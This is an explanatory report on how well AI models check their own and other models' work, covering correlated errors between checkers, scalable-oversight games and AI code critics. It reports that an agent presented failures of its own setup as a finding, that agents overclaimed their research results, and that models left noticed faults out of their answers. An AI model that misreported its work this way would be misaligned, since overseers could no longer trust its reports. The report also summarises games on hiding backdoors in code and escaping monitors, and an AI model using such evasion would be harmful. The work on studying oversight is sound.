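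When facts change, a model can even become better at producing the right answer than at checking answers. In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each invented fact and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer, but they judged both the new and old answers correct. They had never seen a statement that the old answer was wrong, and real-world updates rarely include one. A model could therefore write the current recommended dose of a drug and still approve a leaflet giving the old one.

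Conditions for checking are best where something outside the system determines whether an output works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery. Public benchmarks scored every attempt, so the agents didn't have to judge for themselves whether a method worked. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The overseers still had to trust that the benchmarks measured the right things, but the best methods also did well on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, which makes that trust more reasonable.

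### When producing outruns checking

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) is the best-known early statement of the reversed case. It proposes that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. In symbols, for a task t:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is performance at producing, u is performance on tests of understanding and ε is a reasonably large margin. A person who writes as well as the model should understand the material much better than the model does. This claim is weaker than the claim that models check worse than they write, because it compares models with people.

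The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and crowd workers on 13 language datasets, both at writing a response and at picking the right one from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at picking. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a text when the wrong options were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when their errors were subtle. GPT-4 also wrote a story about friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, and then, when asked about the story, said they had sketched only one design.

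Newer models mostly no longer fail in such simple ways. In *Chronologic*, for example, all the reasoning models could reject their own poor answers when shown the true one alongside them. The reversed case now appears in harder work. In eleven mathematics preprints, the system had done the difficult part and the main conclusions survived, but OpenAI's internal review missed mistakes.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun instead of punishing. The model built a website covering 35 major works, using critic agents to review every word and fact-checkers to compare claims with sources. Mollick and other AI systems found no major factual errors.

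But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, which Mollick called "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The next attempt was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident interpretations of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but hadn't identified any of them itself. This is only one person's experience, but it separates the two abilities unusually well. The model could produce a better version but failed to recognise that the existing one needed replacing.

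### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models more systematically by giving them work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

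Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every one of their outputs if an employee had submitted it.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra did not catch its own mistake. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could generate, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Raising the limit would have been trivial, but GPT-6 Astra would first have had to identify its own setup as a possible cause.

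The failed experiment fits a wider pattern. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round, the leading models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended ones, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still did not meet the employee standard when Hong tested them in November. Epoch's tests are realistic, but they cover few tasks at one organisation, which also set the standard.

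A model biased towards its own work would be an even worse reviewer. It could choose the worse of two versions because it wrote that one, and it would be unlikely to revise its first draft.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and could be more biased. Designers therefore shouldn't expect upgrading to a more capable model to remove the bias.

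Some weaknesses do disappear, though. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Why self-ranking can hide self-preference

Creative writing shows how a model can be a useful judge of its own drafts and still be a poor judge of its own work. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, asked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to write several stories from the same prompt. Each model compared its stories in pairs and picked the one that won most often. The researchers say that a generation-verification gap exists if, for some number of drafts N,

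V(N) − G > 0,

where G is the average quality of a single draft and V(N) is the average quality of the draft the model picks from N. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.2, as the measure of quality. The picked stories beat single drafts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of drafts, and was larger for the 8B model.

All the candidates in this test came from the same model, so a general bias towards its own work would cancel out. Suppose a model writes three drafts that deserve 5, 6 and 7 points out of 10, and a person writes one that deserves 8. If the model adds 2 points to anything it wrote, it scores its drafts 7, 8 and 9. It ranks its own drafts correctly but places its 7-point draft above the person's 8-point one. A designer using only the model's own drafts could therefore measure a healthy gap and still have a reviewer that prefers its own work to something better.

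Self-judgement also becomes less reliable when a model trains against it. Motwani and colleagues found that when they trained a model with a fixed list of criteria, it learned what the judge rewarded and its scores rose almost to the maximum, but independent comparisons showed no consistent improvement in its stories. They had more success when they compared drafts in pairs and introduced the criteria one at a time, with half the weight on the newest. The model then kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

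So the small model's judgements contained information about quality that careful training could extract. They were good enough to rank one draft above another, but they may not be reliable enough to decide whether a story is fit to publish.

### Can better prompts or more computation close the gap?

A system may do poorly on a test of checking only because the designer asked in the wrong way. When Song and colleagues had models label answers as correct or incorrect, some medium-sized models didn't benefit from checking. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the medium and large ones always benefited. Different methods of checking also caught different errors, so combining them helped. A designer should try several methods before concluding that a system can't check its work in a field.

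Repeating the same check is less promising. Suppose a checker approves 20% of wrong outputs. If its mistakes are independent across checks, taking the majority of five verdicts cuts that to about 6%. If it approves the same wrong outputs every time, the rate stays at 20% however many verdicts are taken. The failed proof of the Kamnitzer conjecture, which passed three repeat reviews, looked more like the second case.

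Training a model on its own approved answers has limits too. In *Mind the Gap*, the gap shrank to zero within a few rounds, whatever the model's size, so the model could no longer improve by checking its own answers. The answers also became less varied.

Extra computation can also produce more work without improving anyone's judgement of it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gains. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests that the agents also judged their own results poorly.

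More computation can close some gaps, particularly where errors are random or the prompt was bad. A designer can easily test whether it will help by running the checker several times on the same outputs. If the checker misses the same errors each time, more runs won't help.

### Could the preference be a matter of taste?

Some disagreements between AI and people are clearly about taste. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 made a graphic crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Another organisation might prefer the dense one. People sometimes share the models' taste. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones because they were longer, more informative and more elegantly written.

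Taste can't explain everything, however. GPT-6 Astra was simply wrong to treat runs broken by its own setup as evidence about other models. Mollick found it hard to tell whether the problems with the Auden course came from taste, unclear instructions or a weakness in the AI. Unclear instructions probably don't explain the dull first version, because Mollick had asked for something fun. They are a better explanation for the poetry readings, since the request didn't mention Auden's own views.

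A difference in taste is still a problem for an overseer, because a checker with the wrong standard approves work the user would reject. But it is easier to fix. The designer can write down the standard, remove any sign of who made each version, and ask the model to compare them again. If it agrees with the experts, the original problem was the missing standard. If it still prefers its own version where the experts agree the other is better, the designer should count this as a checking failure.

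A model may often prefer its own work because that work is better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Suppose experts prefer the human version in 60 of 100 pairs and the model's version in 40. If the model prefers its own version in 75, at least 35 of those choices go against the experts. The number of disagreements is more informative than the 75% figure alone.

### Placing a new field

A designer can use a few hundred labelled outputs to determine which of the three cases a field falls into. No study has tested this exact procedure, but each step guards against a problem found in the research.

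1. Draw tasks from the system's real workload and run the system about five times on each. Separate the tasks it usually solves from those it usually fails.
2. For each group, collect about 50 right and 50 wrong outputs. The labels should come from a source that doesn't depend on the system, such as experts, a test suite or what later happened.
3. Include plenty of the system's own mistakes, along with plausible mistakes from people and other systems. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject a silly answer, such as "Banana" for the French capital, much more easily than a plausible one such as "London".
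4. In a fresh session, ask the system to judge each output separately, without saying who wrote it or showing the right answer.
5. Calculate how often the system approves wrong outputs in each group, and how often it rejects right ones. Compare its verdicts on its own mistakes with its verdicts on similar mistakes by others.
6. Repeat the test with a different prompt and with several verdicts per output, and keep whichever method works best. Confirm the result on outputs that played no part in choosing the method.

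The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Field | Wrong outputs approved (tasks it can solve) | Wrong outputs approved (tasks it can't solve) | Right outputs rejected | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 4% | 8% | 6% | Checking is easier and reliable |
| Tax questions | 10% | 64% | 8% | Checking is no easier |
| Chart design | 56% | 62% | 10% | Producing outruns checking |

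The designer should set the acceptable rates based on the stakes, before seeing the results. With only 50 wrong outputs per group, small differences mean little. If a field falls near a boundary, the designer can collect more outputs or treat it as the worse of the two cases.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these separate rates. Davidson and colleagues subtract the score that a checker could get by always giving the more common verdict:

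corrected score = accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

Here α is the share of outputs that are wrong. In model A's normal work, 10% of proofs are wrong, so a checker that approves everything is 90% accurate. Model A's verdicts are right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of the time, which gives a corrected score of −0.5 points. By this measure it is slightly worse than no checker, even though filtering with it makes the approved proofs more accurate. The two measures disagree because verdict accuracy treats rejecting a good proof as just as bad as approving a faulty one, while an overseer will usually care more about approving a faulty one.

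Sometimes a checker approves wrong outputs more often than right ones. Song and colleagues note that even this checker can be useful if the designer has a small set of labelled examples, because the designer can use them to reverse its scores. Reversing the scores only works while the pattern holds, so the designer would need to keep checking the pattern against new labels.

In fields where experts don't agree on labels, the designer can ask them to compare pairs of outputs instead of calling each one right or wrong, and use only the pairs on which they agree. If they rarely agree, the test can't show whether the system can check its own work in that field, and the people who will use the work should keep making the decision themselves.

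## Choosing checkers that make different mistakes

A second checker is only useful if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of flawed outputs. If their mistakes are independent, the second also misses 20% of what the first missed, so 4% of flawed outputs get past both. If the second misses 70% of what the first missed, 14% get past both. Each checker would get the same score in a separate test in both cases, so a designer has to run them on the same outputs to tell the cases apart.

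Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If the errors were independent, they would overlap at a rate of p₁p₂. Any overlap above that comes from correlation. In the 14% example, 0.14 = 0.04 + ρ × 0.16, so the correlation ρ is 0.625.

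A less accurate second checker can be the better choice if its mistakes are independent of the first checker's. If the first misses 20% of errors and the second independently misses 40%, only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% get past both. However, independence also increases false alarms. If either checker can block an output and each wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, together they reject 9.75% of good outputs when those mistakes are independent, but only 5% when they reject the same outputs.

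### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The result still matters for oversight because a common way to check an answer is to have another model answer the same question, and this check misses the error if both models make the same mistake.

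Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing checkers from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

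Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to correct for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The team's own measure, CAPA, has the same form, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

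The team then had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so accuracy explains only part of the effect. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued since 2025, two frontier models may check each other less well than their individual scores suggest.

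Choosing a checker from another model family helps only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 open models accepted the same false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

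This follows from the formula. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the shared misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering each miss rate to 15% cuts them to 6.8%. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing which families its models come from. The family comparison used the models' internal activity instead of their written verdicts, and its results might differ for models that reason before answering.

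### Why adding more checkers has limits

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

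The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The task probably makes the problem look worse than it is in other fields, because people disagreed about many of the sentences and some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes when models judged which of two AI responses was better.

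With three or more checkers, pairwise correlations don't determine how many errors get past all of them. Suppose three checkers each miss 50 of 100 flawed outputs, and each pair has 25 misses in common. If every pair shares the same 25, those outputs get past all three checkers, but if each pair shares a different 25, none do.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested gave wrong answers to the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a model that can't solve a problem may still reject a wrong solution. Even so, a designer who plans to use three checkers should count the errors that all three miss.

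Recent frontier models' errors seem to overlap less when the criteria are clear. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether research reports and transcripts of coding work met specific requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% for the reports and 21% for the coding.

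Suppose two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases, and the overlap is the share of all their errors that both made. Independent errors would overlap by about 4%. An overlap of 16% means each judge repeats about 28% of the other's errors, so the errors are still correlated, but a second judge would catch most of what the first missed. Kohli's judges may have done worse because they were interpreting ambiguous sentences, while these judges were looking for evidence in long documents, where different models can overlook different things.

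A checker should be tested on errors made by the generator it will check, as when a system checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even in a fresh session with the source hidden. Using a different model as the checker avoids this problem, but that model may still miss the kinds of errors the generator tends to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching those of the generator it has to check.

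A designer could collect 200 flawed outputs from the generator, run every candidate checker on them and count the misses each pair shares. Two checkers that each miss 20% would share about 8 misses if their errors were independent, and 28 in the example where both miss the same 14%. The best pair has the fewest shared misses among those with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

### Matching the checker to the field

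The best partner depends on the field. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap method in which the checker reads an answer without writing anything. They measured how improbable the answer was according to the checker, using cross-model perplexity:

CMP = exp[ −(1/T) × Σ log p(tokenₜ) ]

Here T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and p is the probability the checker gives to each token. If the answer is a single token and the checker gives it a probability of 0.8, the CMP is 1.25. If the probability is 0.01, the CMP is 100, which suggests an error.

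The researchers scored this signal by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. How much it helped to have a checker more accurate than the generator varied by field:

- On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam questions, a more accurate checker didn't give a clearly better signal (correlation 0.12). The best results came from models of similar size but different families.
- On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with open answers, a more accurate checker did help (correlation 0.63). The average AUROC was 0.78 for pairs with a large accuracy gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one.
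- On GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems, there was no clear trend (correlation −0.22).

Different training may help a model check exam answers more than trivia answers, because the model can avoid another model's misconception but can't recognise a wrong answer if it lacks the same fact. On TriviaQA, two models with nearly equal accuracy produced an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

The MMLU result doesn't show that equally able models can check each other. In one of the best pairs, both models had about 7 billion parameters, but the checker answered 72% of the questions correctly and the generator 56%. The study also tested only a few pairs, with no model larger than 8 billion parameters and no checker weaker than its generator.

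For arithmetic, the method of checking mattered more than the choice of model. When the checker solved each problem itself and the researchers compared the final answers, the average AUROC on GSM8K was 0.90, versus 0.62 for CMP. On MMLU, the two methods performed almost equally.

A designer could therefore start with a similar-sized model from another family for exam-like questions, a more knowledgeable model for obscure facts, and, for calculations, a checker that redoes the work. These choices still need testing, since the evidence comes from one study of small models.

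Rankings of frontier checkers also change between fields. In the study by Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of research reports, while GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding. GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional requirements as mandatory in coding, but it often accepted partial reasoning in research reports. A designer who chose it for its strictness in coding could therefore get a lenient checker for research.

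### Predicting oversight from general ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict when a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and rate both with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / [1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)]

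where E_G is the overseer's rating at that game and E_H is its opponent's. With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

An AI model's rating at a game can differ from its general rating. The paper uses scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on AI responses, as general ratings. It assumes that general ability makes no difference below some minimum needed to play. Above that minimum, each extra general point adds α points at the game, until the AI plays as well as the game allows. For example, say α is 0.5 for both roles, and an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched. If the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's, its game rating is 200 points higher, and the overseer wins 24% of the time.

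The team fitted these curves to four games and used them to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. These are the estimates for a final system 400 general points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
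|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two AI systems argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Within debate, judges with more general ability did better on questions about common misconceptions, but hardly any better on a set of yes-or-no questions. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

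The approach allows a model's ability to differ between games, but it assumes that any two models with the same general score have the same rating at a given game. This assumption fails for models with uneven abilities. Suppose the general scores of an overseer and its opponent predict an even match, but the opponent's rating at this game is 200 points higher than predicted. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the overseer's own rating is also 200 points lower than predicted, its chance falls to 9%.

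Nested oversight is especially vulnerable to one weak overseer because every step must succeed. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time give a 59% chance of overall success. If one overseer is weak in the relevant field and its chance falls to 24%, the overall chance drops to 16%, even if the other four stay at 90%. Multiplying the chances is valid only if failures at different steps are unrelated, which is doubtful if all the models share a weakness. A designer can still use the Elo formula, but the ratings should come from games played in the field where the system will work.

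### Tests and proof checkers

Test suites and proof checkers work well alongside AI models because they make different mistakes from the models. An AI reviewer may accept a false step because the argument around it is fluent, but fluency doesn't affect a proof checker, which only tests whether each step follows from the rules.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to check every step. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This theorem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, means that no method can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. Earlier that month, the startup Physical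 Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, also with a Lean certificate.

Lean checks the steps of these proofs, so nobody has to trust the models that wrote them or ask other models to review them. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. A formal version of VP ≠ VNP has to define what counts as a method of calculation. If that definition accidentally prevented a calculation from using an intermediate result twice, Lean would still accept a valid proof, but the theorem would be weaker than VP ≠ VNP.

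Smaller details can also change the meaning of a statement. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem with contradictory assumptions, such as one about numbers that are both even and odd, is true no matter what it concludes. Authors can also add unproved assumptions or leave gaps marked "sorry", so a reviewer should have Lean list all the assumptions and gaps the final theorem depends on.

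People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. They can test the definitions by using them to prove familiar facts. For VP ≠ VNP, one test is to prove that the determinant, a similar quantity known to be easy to compute, counts as easy under the formal definition. Human experts can also check the argument itself. According to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), experts have gone through that proof and understood it.

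Test suites leave more unchecked because they try only some of the possible inputs. In the Backdoor Code game, for example, a successful backdoor had to pass all the original tests and still give the wrong output on an input the attacking model chose.

Tests can also omit part of what people want. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues that tests and code leave out much of a project's intent, such as which unit a field uses or why a program stops retrying after a certain number of attempts. The paper promotes the author's own tool without measuring its effect, but this point doesn't depend on the tool.

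If the same model writes the code and the tests, both can contain the same mistake. A model that thinks a distance should be in miles will write code that uses miles and a test that expects miles, and the test will pass even if the customer wanted kilometres. A person or a different model should write at least some of the tests from the original request, without seeing the code.

### False confidence when AI checks AI

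Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence, as correlated blind spots propagate". Their argument is economic, not experimental, but a simple calculation shows how this false confidence could arise.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 flawed outputs. One AI checker misses 200 of them, and people who review everything it approves catch half of those, so 100 reach users. The company then adds a second AI checker that also misses 20%. It assumes the two checkers' errors are independent, expects only 40 flawed outputs to get past both, and stops the human review. If both checkers actually miss the same 140, then 140 flawed outputs reach users, up from 100.

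The second checker led to harm partly because the company also reduced human review. If the company had kept the human review and people still caught half of the remaining errors, only 70 would have reached users. A designer should measure how many errors all the checkers miss before reducing human review, and shouldn't exempt outputs from review just because every AI checker approved them.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The designer gives both checkers two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share a mistake. In the paper's example, two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error.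 The other 4 errors look like ordinary agreement.

This method gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors. When the researchers applied it to models' written verdicts and corrected for a tendency to say yes, it revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Checkers that rarely contradict themselves can pass the test and still share many mistakes.

To estimate how many flawed outputs both checkers miss, people have to check a random sample of the outputs that both approved. If they examine 300 and find 12 flawed, about 4% of the approved outputs are flawed, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

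## Using AI critiques, and critiques of those critiques

The checkers discussed so far mostly gave verdicts, whereas a critic gives the judge a specific claim to confirm or reject. Critiques work best when they contain what *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a witness, which is evidence of an error that a judge can verify from a small part of the output. Examples include a failing test and a counterexample to a lemma. A judge who could not verify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether step 12 follows from step 11.

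A valid witness, meaning checkable evidence of a flaw, proves that the output is wrong. If these critics find none within their budget, the output may still be wrong. A critic can fail by missing a real flaw or by reporting one that doesn't exist.

### What a critic does to the error rate

Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It raises 240 flags, of which 160 are correct and 80 are false alarms. The judge accepts the other 760 outputs, and 40 of those are wrong.

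If q is the share of wrong outputs, d the share of wrong outputs flagged and f the share of right outputs flagged, then

errors among accepted outputs = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

false alarms among flags = (1 − q)f / [qd + (1 − q)f]

The table compares this critic with one that performs near chance, flagging 30% of wrong outputs and 25% of right ones. The last column applies the good critic to a better system that is wrong only 2% of the time.

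| | Good critic, 20% wrong | Near-chance critic, 20% wrong | Good critic, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 160 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| Right outputs flagged | 80 of 800 | 200 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Errors among accepted outputs | 5.3% | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| False alarms among flags | 33% | 77% | 86% |

The near-chance critic is almost useless. A person who investigates its 260 flags will find 60 wrong outputs, compared with about 52 in 260 outputs picked at random. The last column shows that when the system improves and the critic stays the same, most of the flags become false alarms, and the judge has to read about seven of them to find one real error.

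These figures assume that every flag on a wrong output points to a real flaw. If the critic flags a wrong output for an invented reason, a careful judge will reject the criticism and may then accept the output. A designer measuring d should count only critiques that identify a real flaw.

### Early experiments with critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. People who could see up to eight AI critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Some of those extra flaws could have been plausible but wrong, so the team also tested people on summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The writers considered about the same share of people's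 criticisms valid in both cases (73% alone, 71% with the critiques).

The same team tested whether models explain all the flaws they can detect. They compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two answers. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. On summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques, so the model had information about quality that its critiques left out. This gap was no smaller in larger models. It also appeared on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Some of the missing information may not have been about flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might recognise a careless writer's style.

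Newer models can also leave out problems they have noticed. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on recommendation requests with a faulty premise. In 27% of the cases where a model's reasoning identified the fault, its final answer didn't mention it. A designer should therefore ask a critic for a score as well as a critique, and send the output to a person if the score is low but the critique names no problems.

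In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. To train their critic, CriticGPT, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each bug and then rank several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could tell good critiques from bad ones much more easily. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

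CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who started with CriticGPT's critique and edited it were more thorough than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments but added their own less often, so they probably tended to miss the bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

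The team also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that had been rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the 6% seems to cover answers rated flawless in general. Still, CriticGPT directed people to bad answers that ordinary rating had missed, even though about three-quarters of its flags were not serious.

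### AI code review in practice

Code review is now the largest real-world test of AI critics. Software teams review each proposed change, or pull request, before adding it to a program, so an AI critic fits easily into their work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025.

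Researchers usually measure these tools by precision, the share of comments that are valid, and recall, the share of real flaws that the comments catch. The good critic in the first column of the table has a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%. Recall is harder to measure in real code because nobody has a complete list of the flaws.

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, get around this by watching what developers do. They count a comment as valid if the developer then changes the code to address it. Recall is the share of the issues fixed after the review that the tool had raised. Using an AI model to match comments with changes, they scored more than 500,000 pull requests. These are the results for three of the tools, with the figures marked "about" worked out from the tools' combined scores:

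| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic Dev AI | 75.5% | 46.6% |
| Greptile | 72.6% | about 37% |
| CodeRabbit | about 55% | 49.9% |

CodeRabbit had the highest recall of any tool, but it missed half of the issues that developers fixed. The true share it missed is probably higher, because flaws that neither the tool nor the developer noticed aren't counted. Precision is also uncertain, because developers ignore some valid comments. Experts who examined 150 comments judged that 60.7% identified real issues. Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and one works for Greptile.

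Recall also falls sharply on large changes. A score combining precision and recall was nearly 28 points lower for pull requests of 1,000 lines or more than for those of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because recall fell. A long list of findings can hide this, since a tool that finds seven issues in a large change could still miss ten. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's own tool finds something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. It also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, although engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. None of these figures measures how many bugs the tool misses.

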